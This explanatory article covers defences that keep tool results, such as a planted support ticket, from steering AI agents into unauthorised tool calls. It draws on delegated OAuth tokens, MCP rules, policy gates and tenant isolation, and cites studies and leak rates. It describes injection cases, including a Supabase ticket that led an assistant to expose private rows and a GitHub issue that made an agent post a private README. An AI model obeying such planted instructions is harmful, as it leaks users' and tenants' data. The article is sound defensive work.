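# Preventing Tool Results from Triggering Unauthorised Tool Calls in AI Agents

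## How a tool result can cause an unauthorised tool call

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task and a set of tools, such as a mailbox, a file store or a ticketing system, and lets the model choose which to use. In a tool call, the model names a function and supplies values for its parameters, and ordinary software runs the function. The tool result is whatever the function returns, such as a web page, an email or a database row. Some calls only read data, while side-effecting calls change something outside the agent or send data out, such as by sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment.

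The model reads each tool result before it chooses the next call, so anyone who can get text into a tool result can try to influence that choice. For example, a stranger who opens a support ticket has no account on the company's systems, but the agent that reads the ticket does. By writing instructions in the ticket, the stranger may be able to make the agent use its account on their behalf. Developers train models to disregard such instructions. They also put checks outside the model, in the code that runs or refuses each tool call.

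### The agent loop

Take an invented case. A bookkeeper works for two client companies, Birch and Cedar, and her entitlement (the full set of records her account may open) covers both. She asks an agent to read Birch's latest ticket, find the invoice it mentions and email that invoice to Birch's billing contact. The work then goes round a loop:

1. The application assembles the model's input, or context: the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the bookkeeper's request.
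2. The model processes the context and outputs a tool call, here a call to read Birch's latest ticket.
3. Software outside the model receives that output, runs the function with the agent's credentials and gets the text of the ticket back.
4. The software adds the text to the context, after the bookkeeper's request.
5. The model processes the whole context again, ticket included, and outputs the next call: a search for the invoice whose number appears in the ticket.

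The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer instead of a call. A normal run of this task takes about four calls, one each to fetch the ticket, fetch the invoice, look up the billing contact's address and send the email.

The model can only output text that names an email function, and no email is sent until the software acts on that text. Developers can add an enforcement point, which is code that allows or refuses each call before it runs.

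Tool results also stay in the context, so a planted instruction can take effect later. The ticket, for example, is still there when the model composes the email several calls later. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences on authorising agents' calls, assumes an attacker whose text may cause a harmful call only after several normal searches and reads. A check that compares each call only with the tool result just before it would miss that attack.

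### Why the model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

A language model receives its standing instructions, the request and the ticket as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the same computation over the whole sequence produces the next output. A well-written database application, by contrast, sends its commands separately from the values a customer types into a form, so the database never interprets those values as commands. Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins, and they train models to give a user's words more weight than a tool result. This helps, but the marks are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency that can fail on wording the training did not cover.

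The wording of a tool result often does not show whether it is data or an instruction. A sentence in a ticket asking for an invoice is plain data if the user wants a summary of the ticket, but close to an instruction if the user wants the agent to deal with the ticket. Using a second model to screen tool results for attacks does not remove the problem. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* points out that the screening model has to process the same untrusted text, and that earlier researchers have manipulated such detectors in the same way.

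In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent will read, in order to change what the agent does. Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, researchers had mostly assumed the attacker was the person typing into the chat window. The paper argues that retrieval "blurs the line" between data and instructions, because text fetched from elsewhere can steer the model as the user's own words do. It demonstrates attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion tools and test applications built for the study. Bing's sidebar could read the page the user had open, and text on that page could affect it even if the user couldn't see the text.

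An attacker can leave the text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to a mailbox that an assistant processes. The planted text can be short and just direct the model to fetch longer instructions. Greshake and colleagues also observed that an attacker might not need to script every step, because the model could work out some of them from a goal alone. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that the attack works on real products, but not how often. Some of the harms they described, such as a slanted summary or a scam link in the chat, need no side-effecting call, so a check on tool calls would not prevent them.

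### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is older than language models. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks the authority to do something gets the program to do it for them using its own legitimate authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

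The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. It collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file there, so the operators gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Customers could also name a file of their own to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

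Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and could not state which one it was using for a given write. No single line of code was wrong. Hardy considers having the compiler check file names but finds no rule that works, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, some might have legitimate access to SYSX, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. Changing the access rules made things worse, because each new permission created security holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. By the last time he wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen logical operators.

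An agent with the bookkeeper's login is in much the same position as the Tymshare compiler, but it is harder to defend. The Tymshare customer had to put the file name in a field meant for file names, while a stranger writing a ticket can put a request anywhere in the text. The stranger also has no authority over the bookkeeper's files. The compiler had to identify whose authority it was using, whereas the agent has to determine which of the bookkeeper's many permissions she meant it to use for this job.

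Ambient authority makes a deputy easy to confuse. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system grants the request based on the program's identity, without checking the purpose of the request. An agent logged in as the bookkeeper can open a Cedar invoice by naming it, regardless of where the name came from. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer at Tymshare would have had to supply a token for the billing file, which the customer did not have.

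*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight rules for designing protection mechanisms, two of which apply to the same fault. Least privilege means that a program should run with only the permissions its job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. The bookkeeper's task requires one Birch ticket, one Birch invoice and one recipient, far less than her account allows.

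Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, every tool call has to pass the enforcement point, including retries and calls made late in a long task. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision. An approval for one email is weak evidence that the next is authorised, since the next may have a different recipient.

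### What counts as a violation

Security people often describe the goal as stopping the model from being fooled. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* sets a different one, and it is easier to test. The paper writes a run of the agent as a sequence:

X = (U, c₁, O₁, …, cₜ, Oₜ)

U is the user's request, each c is a tool call and each O is the tool result that follows it (the paper calls it an observation). A call consists of a tool and the values of its parameters. A violation at step t is then:

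Violation(cₜ) = Execute(cₜ) and not Permitted(cₜ, given U and the legitimate steps before t)

A violation occurs only when the model outputs an unauthorised call and the software runs it. Suppose the model follows a planted instruction and outputs a call to email Cedar's invoices to a stranger. If the enforcement point refuses the call, no violation has occurred. If the model makes the same call by mistake, with no attacker involved, and the software runs it, that is a violation but not an attack. The paper counts an attack as successful when a tool result from an untrusted source induced the violation.

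The clause about earlier steps is also needed, because a permitted call may depend on details the user never gave. The bookkeeper never mentioned a file identifier, but the email call needs one. The agent gets it from a search that her request permitted, so the email call is permitted too. The earlier step must be "legitimate" so that an attacker cannot use one unauthorised step to authorise the next.

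Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a call is permitted. The definition specifies what counts as permitted, but nobody has a procedure that computes this exactly from a sentence of English. Any real check is an approximation, such as a list of allowed recipients or another model's judgement of what the user meant. The paper's system, SARA, relies partly on such judgements, and the paper counts it as a failure of the defence if SARA wrongly allows a call that an attacker induced.

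### Instantiation and expansion

The crude way to satisfy the definition is to let no tool result influence any later call. The agent would choose every call and parameter value before reading any results. This would stop the attack, but it would also prevent most useful work. The bookkeeper's agent, for example, cannot choose which invoice to fetch until it has read the ticket. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can identify the file only by searching.

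The paper therefore distinguishes between instantiating a task and expanding it. A tool result instantiates a task when it fills in a detail the task needs, and expands it when it adds an action, target or recipient that the user did not authorise. Checks have to stop expansion while still allowing instantiation, which agents need to complete tasks.

Now suppose that whoever wrote Birch's ticket included an invoice number but also asked for Cedar's invoices, for a copy of everything to be sent to an address outside both companies, and for the files to be put in a publicly shared folder.

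| What the ticket contains | Effect on the task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice number | Instantiation | The bookkeeper asked for the invoice the ticket mentions, and the number identifies it |
| A request for Cedar's invoices | Expansion | New target: her request concerns Birch alone |
| A request to copy an outside address | Expansion | New recipient: she named only Birch's billing contact |
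| A request for a publicly shared folder | Expansion | New action: she asked for an email and no sharing |

These expansions differ in how easily an ordinary access-control system could catch them. The bookkeeper is allowed to open Cedar's records at any time, so a check on her account would let that call through. The copy to an outside address uses the same tool the task requires, with one extra value in one field. The shared folder requires a tool the task doesn't need, so it is probably the easiest to catch.

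Fetching Cedar's invoices and doing nothing further with them is a violation under the formal definition, because the call ran and her request did not permit it. It is not in the paper's tally of successful attacks, which covers only unauthorised effects outside the agent, because a read on its own has none. A firm that has promised Cedar confidentiality might well prefer the stricter formal definition, since a single bad email is enough to leak the invoices once they are in the context.

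The line is not always this clear. Suppose the ticket also contained a new email address for Birch's billing contact. The bookkeeper left the agent to find the address, so the ticket technically fills a gap in her request, but it also determines who receives the invoice. Whether this is instantiation depends on where she would expect the address to come from, and most bookkeepers would expect it to come from the customer record.

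Vague requests cause more trouble because they give the author of a tool result far more room to add to the job. If she had typed only "deal with Birch's latest ticket", the ticket would define much of the job. No sensible reading of that request would cover Cedar's invoices, but it is less clear whether it would cover the shared folder. A user can also tell an agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes that case because the user has let the document's author decide what the agent should do.

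### How often current models still follow injected instructions

If models reliably refused to act on expansions, checks outside them would matter much less. The best models have become hard for attackers to steer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results on 1,130 attacks drawn from a benchmark that Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan, UK and US government testing institutes, and other developers. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts had a 2.0% chance of success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic was comparing its own model with a competitor's, but the conditions did not obviously favour Opus 5, since Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and tested the others through public services that may have had some.

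A low success rate per attempt can still leave an agent exposed to an attacker who can try many times. In a separate test on coding tasks, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had refined its methods against earlier models, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, Opus 5 gave way in only 0.56% of attempts, but it did so at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the system they are attacking and risk detection each time they try. That is fair, but someone who can open one support ticket can usually open many, and needs only one to work.

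Attack success rates also vary widely between tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from autumn 2026, planted attacks in long office tasks of the kind companies now give to agents. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 10.0% of cases, against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 7.6% and against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the most resistant model on the list, in 2.4%. Across the original 21 models, the figure was 34.9%. PromptArmor is a security vendor with an interest in the results, but Anthropic's own numbers vary just as widely. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 2.6% of the time within fifteen attempts, but without safeguards they succeeded in 71 of 129 browser scenarios. A company cannot assume that a model's score on one kind of work holds for another.

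The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the same 129 browser scenarios. The model was tested with safeguards that inspect incoming tool results and block dangerous-looking outgoing calls. With the safeguards off and extended reasoning on, according to Anthropic, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129. The result is therefore better evidence for checks around the model than for the model's own resistance. The sample is also small. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

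Those safeguards also rely partly on learned models, which can misjudge. A rule in ordinary code does not process the ticket's wording. If the email function refuses every recipient except the billing contact in Birch's customer record, nothing written in the ticket can cause the agent to email the invoice to anyone else. Someone still has to derive that rule from the bookkeeper's one-sentence request. Her account permissions don't help much, because they let her open both clients' files and email anyone.

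## Whose permissions a tool call uses

Every tool call carries a credential, such as a password, key or token, to its target system. That system checks what the credential permits, then runs or refuses the call. The choice of credential therefore limits what a planted instruction can achieve.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest arrangement is a shared service account, where the agent uses its own login for every user. That login has to cover every user's needs, so text planted in one user's session can make the agent access data that only other users should see. The tool's logs also show only the agent's name, not which user it was working for.

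Alternatively, the agent can log in with the bookkeeper's credentials. It can't exceed her rights, but it gets all of them, including many that have nothing to do with invoices. The tools cannot distinguish her actions from the agent's.

A delegated credential is narrower, because it permits only what both the user and the agent may do. If U is the set of things the bookkeeper may do, and A is the set of things her firm lets this agent do for anyone, the delegated credential permits the intersection:

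D = U ∩ A

Suppose the firm has a third client, Elm, that a colleague handles. The firm lets the agent read any client's records and send email, but not share folders.

| Right | Bookkeeper (U) | Agent (A) | Delegated credential (U ∩ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Birch's records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read Cedar's records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read Elm's records | No | Yes | No |
| Send email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
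| Share a folder publicly | Yes | No | No |

With a service account, the agent has every right in the A column no matter who is asking, so a Birch ticket could lead it to Elm's records. With the bookkeeper's login, it has every right in the U column, including public sharing. The delegated credential removes both risks, but the agent can still access Cedar's records and email.

### A credential that could read everything

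In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how much damage an over-privileged credential can do. They targeted a database on Supabase, a hosting service for app developers. They connected it to Cursor, an AI coding assistant, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In their scenario, customers submit support tickets and a developer asks the assistant to list the latest ones.

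The database used row-level security, rules that limit which rows each account can read or change. *When AI Has Root*, an analysis by the security vendor Pomerium, describes each party's permissions. Customers could create their own tickets and messages. Support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The assistant used the service_role account, which is exempt from row-level security and could run any query on any table. One ticket contained instructions to fetch private data and write it into a text field that the customer could see.

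Supabase's own account, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (bilharmer, 2025), stresses that nobody had reported a Supabase customer losing data through MCP, and it rejects the claim that MCP "bypasses" row-level security. The researchers quoted by Willison (2025) had written that service_role bypasses all row-level security protections. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The database enforced its rules, but they exempted the account the assistant was using, and bilharmer accepts that the server had higher privileges in this case.

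Limiting the assistant to the developer's rights would probably not have helped, because a developer can usually read the whole database. The agent's own permissions had to be narrower. If the assistant had used the support staff's account, it could still have listed the tickets, but its query for private data would have failed. Supabase had also tried to protect the model by wrapping query results in warnings and experimenting with classifiers. According to bilharmer, these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

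Noma Security found a similar problem in 2026 in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on code repositories. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that replied to public issues but could also read the organisation's private repositories. According to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*, a planted issue made the agent post a private repository's README as a public comment. GitHub's guidance already recommended minimal permissions, and replying to a public issue does not normally require access to private code.

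### One delegated call, step by step

Delegated credentials usually rely on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. The program receives an access token, which it attaches to each request. When the bookkeeper's agent fetches Birch's invoice, the sequence can go like this:

1. The bookkeeper logs in through her browser and approves the agent's access. An authorisation server, which issues tokens for the firm, gives the agent application a token that identifies her.
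2. The application asks to exchange that token for a narrower one, in the format that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define. Its request contains her token, a second token that identifies the agent, the name of the invoice server and the access it wants.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and checks that this agent may act for her. It then issues a new token for the invoice server.
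4. The application attaches the new token to the call. The invoice server checks that the token has not expired, names this server and covers reading invoices. It then checks its own records to see whether the bookkeeper may open this particular invoice.

The application handles all of the tokens, so the model never needs to have them in its context, where planted text might get it to reveal them. The token from step 3 could contain:

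```
{
  "sub": "bookkeeper",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" },
  "aud": "invoice-server",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791331260
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the person whose authority the call uses, and "act" identifies the agent using it. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the server that should accept the token. The "scope" field gives the kind of access, and "exp" gives the expiry time in seconds since 1970. In Jones and colleagues' worked example, the token lasts one minute.

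A token can also leave out the "act" field, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The invoice server then can't distinguish the agent from the bookkeeper. It can still enforce a narrow scope, but it can't apply a rule specific to the agent or record which of the two made the call.

The standard defines how to request a narrower token, but each firm decides how narrow the token should be. An authorisation server could comply with the format and still grant whatever the agent requests, up to the bookkeeper's full rights, without limiting the token to permissions the agent is also allowed to have.

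Naming the server matters because most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) defines the field an application uses to name its target server, so that the authorisation server can restrict the token to that target. A server that receives such a token cannot reuse it elsewhere. If a token names two servers, either of them can use it at the other.

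Combining requests also adds rights that the agent doesn't need. A token's rights are the Cartesian product of its scopes and its servers, so two scopes at two servers give four combinations. Suppose the agent needs to read invoices and send email, and it asks for one token that covers reading and sending at both the invoice server and the mail server. That token also lets it read the bookkeeper's mailbox. Two separate tokens avoid this, and Campbell and colleagues encourage applications to name one server per token.

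### What MCP requires

The current MCP specification, revised on 28 July 2026, makes parts of this sequence compulsory. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an agent application to name its target server in every authorisation and token request, whether or not the authorisation server supports the field. Each tool server must verify that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for that tool server, and must refuse any other token.

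A tool server often has to call another service. The invoice server, for example, might fetch its documents from a storage service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from forwarding the bookkeeper's token to that service, even though this would be easy. The invoice server needs a separate token from the storage service's authorisation server, and "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client."

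The ban prevents a confused deputy problem between services. If the storage service accepted tokens meant for the invoice server, any service that obtained one could use it to open the bookkeeper's files, and the storage service would treat the request as hers.

These rules have gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a server that runs as a local program instead takes its credentials from its environment, where the credential may be a long-lived key with broad rights. More importantly, the rules address stolen and misdirected tokens, so they don't stop an agent that follows a planted instruction, because that agent presents a valid token to the right server.

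### Deciding each call by policy

A scope such as "invoices:read" covers a whole class of calls. To decide on a single invoice, an enforcement point can consult a policy engine, which is a program that evaluates written rules. The engine takes four inputs: the actor (the person or service on whose authority the call runs), the action, the resource and the context, such as which agent is making the call. Here is an illustrative rule for the bookkeeper's firm in Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent:

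```
package invoices

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "read_invoice"
    input.context.agent == "invoice-agent"
    input.resource.client in data.clients[input.actor]
}
```

The "default" line refuses every call that no rule allows. The rule below it lets the invoice agent read an invoice if the invoice belongs to one of the actor's clients. The bookkeeper's clients are Birch and Cedar, so the engine would refuse a call to read Elm's invoice.

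The enforcement point must get these inputs from sources that planted text cannot alter. It should take the actor and the agent from the verified token, and look up the invoice's client in the invoice database. If it took the client's name from the model's output, a planted instruction could cause the model to label an Elm invoice as Birch's and so get it past the check.

### Compiling written policies into gates

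Most organisations write their policies in prose, so somebody has to translate them into a form that software can enforce. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does most of this automatically. It produces a gate, a set of rules that ordinary code applies to each tool call in microseconds without consulting a language model.

Each rule lists the tools it covers, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its condition holds, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its condition holds. If a fact that the condition depends on is missing, a precondition rule blocks the call, while a forbidden rule lets it through. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

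The compiler works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using conditions from a fixed list that a person has prepared. It does this five times, and the compiler later keeps only the rules that win a majority vote.
3. Code compares each candidate with the definitions of the tools, and repairs or rejects candidates that cannot work.
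4. Code writes out the surviving rules, with a record of every repair and rejection.

The third pass was essential. One retail policy told the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have proceeded. Structural defects like this affected 29 of the 79 raw candidates for an airline policy and 7 of the 53 for a retail policy. After duplicates and minority candidates dropped out, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

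A well-formed rule can still be wrong. Yu and colleagues look for such errors by replaying the rules over recordings of an agent that had no gate. In a telecom test, the compiler had produced a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time such a request makes sense. The replay showed that this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

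The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, and ignores the model's claims. Text in a ticket saying that the user has approved a transfer therefore does not count as approval. The gate does rely on structured fields in tool results, such as the class of a booking, and the tests did not include an attacker who could alter those fields.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and on AgentDojo, which plants instructions in the data that agents read during simulated tasks. The agent in these runs was a small open-weight model.

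| Test | Measure | No gate | NOMOS gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | State-changing calls that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| τ²-bench, retail | State-changing calls that broke policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Attack success rate | 46.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, banking | Benign utility (tasks completed with no attack) | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The τ²-bench figures are the firmer evidence, because the benchmark supplied the policies and a separate set of hand-written rules scored the results. The figures depend partly on how strictly the rule about customer confirmation is read. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline rate without a gate falls to 36.8%. The gated airline agent made far fewer changes, 116 against 353, yet its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. That difference could be chance, but the gain was statistically significant when a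 task counted only if the agent succeeded two, three or four times.

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they revised the banking policy after looking at runs without attacks. In 8 of 288 banking attacks, the agent still diverted the payment to someone the account holder had paid before. The policy allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks because the money never reached the attacker.

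The loss of legitimate work varied widely. In AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, one repair to the rules stopped the 15 out of 105 attacks that had been succeeding, but cut benign utility from 57.1% to 14.3%. The gate works worst on tasks where the agent must act on something it reads. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill. The gate blocks payments to both the attacker's account and the genuine one, so it prevents instantiation of the task as well as expansion.

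### Passing rights to a sub-agent

Agents can delegate work to other agents. Suppose an agent that may only read tickets asks a filing agent to fetch an invoice. If the authorisation server gives the filing agent every permission that it and the bookkeeper share, the ticket agent gains access to invoices just by asking. An instruction planted in a ticket could exploit this by getting the ticket agent to ask for an invoice.

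To prevent this, each handover should keep or remove rights and never add any. If A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of rights that the firm gives each agent in the chain, the last agent should have at most:

Dₙ = U ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

The filing agent usually needs fewer rights than the ticket agent, since its job here is to fetch one Birch invoice. The rule is awkward because the first agent must hold every right its sub-agents will need, even if it never uses them itself. A firm could instead give the filing agent its own rights and have it accept only narrow requests, but the filing agent would then be a deputy that the ticket agent might confuse into misusing those rights.

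Token exchange can make this reduction. The first agent trades its token for a narrower one that names the sub-agent in the "act" field, with the first agent nested inside it. Under the standard, a tool server must base its decision on the current agent and the token's main fields, and treat the earlier agents as information only. The invoice server can therefore log the whole chain, but it cannot refuse a call because an earlier agent lacked the right. So the authorisation server has to remove rights at each exchange, which the standard permits but does not require. Revoking the first agent's token does not automatically revoke the sub-agent's, so short expiry times are important.

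Standards for delegating permissions to agents are still unsettled. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications supply the components but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user. The proposal, an individual draft and not yet a standard, would have each token identify the registered application, the person who authorised the work and the agent doing it.

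### What an actor check lets through

Birch's ticket contains three planted requests. If the firm has done everything well, the agent reading them has a short-lived delegated token for each server, and a policy engine checks the actor's rights on every call.

The request for a publicly shared folder fails because the firm never gave the agent the right to share folders. The call for Cedar's invoices succeeds because its token is valid and both the bookkeeper and the agent may read Cedar's records. The email to the outside address also succeeds, because both of them may send email to any address.

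She does Cedar's books, so her firm can't permanently remove her access to Cedar. To refuse the call for Cedar's invoices, the firm needs a limit that applies to this job alone, such as a credential that covers only Birch.

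## Keeping tool calls within the right tenant

Birch, Cedar and Elm are tenants of the firm's invoice system. A tenant is a customer whose data must be kept separate from other customers' data, even though they all share the same software and usually the same database tables. In most shared systems, the caller names a tenant in each request, and the system checks that the caller may see that tenant's data. This check works for ordinary programs but protects much less when a language model fills in the tenant's name.

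### What a tenant check leaves within reach

Suppose the invoice tool takes the tenant as a parameter:

```
get_invoices(tenant="birch", status="unpaid")
```

The server gets the bookkeeper's identity from her token, looks up her entitlement and refuses the call if the tenant isn't in it. Otherwise, it adds a filter to the database query so it returns only that tenant's rows.

In an ordinary web application, the bookkeeper clicks on Birch and the page's code sends "birch". An attacker who wanted to send a different value would have to change the code or steal her login. In an agent, the model writes the value, and its context may include a stranger's ticket. If the ticket gets the model to write "cedar", every check still works as designed, and the server returns Cedar's invoices because the bookkeeper is entitled to access them.

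Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, put this as a formula. If p is the actor and E(p) is the set of tenants in the actor's entitlement, then one successful injection can reach:

Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), over every tenant t in E(p)

Suppose a senior colleague handles 40 of the firm's 500 clients, each with 300 invoices, and asks the agent for a single Birch invoice. The check blocks the other 460 clients, but the agent can still reach 40 × 300 = 12,000 invoices when the task needs only one. Any of the 40 clients' tickets could also contain planted text, so there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways for one client's ticket to expose another's data, compared with two for a colleague who handles two clients.

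### Taking the choice away from the model

Baig and colleagues released their preprint in September 2026. Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the hotel-management system they tested, and they offer their data and code only on request. They argue that testing can only estimate how often a model fails, so a design should not depend on the model naming the right tenant. Theirs has five properties, which they call invariants:

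1. No tool has a parameter that selects a tenant. The tool that lists reservations takes a status, a start date and a maximum number of rows, but no hotel.
2. The set of permitted tenants comes only from a signed token. A gateway discards any identity the client states elsewhere in the request, and the server verifies the signature.
3. Code below the tool adds the tenant filter, so a developer who writes a new tool can't leave it out.
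4. The filter applies to every tenant-owned table that a query uses, and the server checks the user's role before it builds the query.
5. All results pass through one function that removes personal details the job doesn't need. It masks contact details and reduces dates of birth to a year, but it keeps guests' names because front-desk staff need them.

The server also has to parse the token correctly. During development, the parser accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same tenant. The parser now accepts only the digits 0 to 9.

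In the authors' experience, developers most often miss the rule about filtering every table. When a query joins two tables, a filter on one doesn't restrict the other. In the hotel system, a shared registry could link a returning guest's booking at one hotel to a customer record that a different hotel had created. An agent that restricted its query to the first hotel's reservations could therefore leak contact details from the second hotel's records, even without an attack. About two fifths of the relationships between tables had at least one row that linked to another tenant's data, and in the worst relationship 15.72% of rows did.

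### The 373-trial experiment

Baig and colleagues tested the effect of the tenant parameter by giving agents hotel tasks on behalf of a user who was entitled to three hotels but was working on one. They compared three versions of the tools. The first had a hotel parameter, which the server correctly checked against the user's entitlement. The second had no hotel parameter, and the server took the hotel from the session. The third had the checked parameter plus a standing instruction telling the model never to retrieve another hotel's data.

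Most trials used one of three methods to try to get another hotel's data. In the first, the user's message made an ordinary-sounding request for a comparison with another hotel. In the second, the user's message contained a fake directive from a higher authority. In the third, a tool returned a guest note with an instruction planted in it. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed that the agent had received another hotel's rows.

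With the checked parameter, the leaks were as follows:

| Model | Ordinary request | Fake directive | Planted guest note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 (three versions) | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open-weight models | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
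| Total | 26 of 41 | 37 of 66 | 9 of 66 |

In the paper's headline result, the server served all 26 out-of-scope calls that followed an ordinary request, which was inevitable because it allows any hotel in the entitlement. This result doesn't measure indirect prompt injection, since the request was in the user's own message and the user was entitled to see both hotels. A real user might have wanted the comparison. The planted guest notes are the closest match to a malicious ticket, and they caused 9 leaks in 66 trials, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The variation in leak rates is a stronger argument for removing the parameter, because a company that changed models could go from no leaks to leaks in half of such trials without altering its own code.

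Without the parameter, the tool never served another hotel's data. But 12 of the 56 trials with the ordinary request ended in a leak, because the agent could write to the place where the test system kept the session's scope. The remedy is to carry the scope in a signed token that the agent can't produce or alter, and the company's deployed system already does this. Its server refused all seven test requests with missing, altered or unsigned credentials. The authors didn't test end to end whether it accepts a valid token.

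The standing instruction, a sentence or two of text, also worked, with no leaks in 33 trials of the ordinary request. It cut Claude's leaks from 18 in 18 trials to none in 18. The other 15 trials used GPT-5.6, which had declined these requests even without the instruction. With so few trials, the true leak rate could still be as high as 10%.

Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials that combined an injected instruction with either of these two versions. This adds little evidence that the versions prevent leaks, because they ran those trials only on Claude and GPT-5.6, which had resisted every injection even with the plain parameter. They did not run them on Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 mini. They also learned little about lost work, since only three of the 373 trials used a harmless request.

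### Database rules or an application module

Every query needs a tenant filter. If each tool adds its own, a service with 40 tools and 50 tenant-owned tables has up to 2,000 places where a developer could forget it, and a query without the filter returns extra rows instead of an error. Baig and colleagues compare two ways to add the filter in one place.

The database itself can apply the filter. PostgreSQL and SQL Server, among others, have row-level security for this. MySQL does not, so the authors built restricted views, which are stored queries that return only the rows within the session's scope. The application's account can read the views but not the underlying tables.

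The alternative is a single application module that builds every query and always includes the tenant filter. The function that runs queries accepts only what this module produces, so a tool that passes in its own query text causes an error. This approach also works for teams that aren't allowed to change the database.

| | Row-level security or restricted views | Application module |
|---|---|---|
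| Change to the database | A rule or view for each table | None |
| A developer forgets the filter | The database applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| Code bypasses the filter | The database refuses the query | The code can read every tenant's rows |

The effect of a bypass depends on the account each option uses. With views, code that skips the application's usual path still uses an account with no rights to the tables. With the module, the account can read everything, and only the module's code restricts it. Row-level security has a similar weakness if the account is exempt from the rules, as the assistant's was in the Supabase demonstration.

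Fandaqah uses the module in production. The authors analysed the server's code and found that every tool reached the database through it, but any tool added later must do the same. They tested the views only on a local copy of the system. The views also have a gap on MySQL, where the application's account can change the variable that holds the session's scope. A database with a read-only session setting doesn't have this problem.

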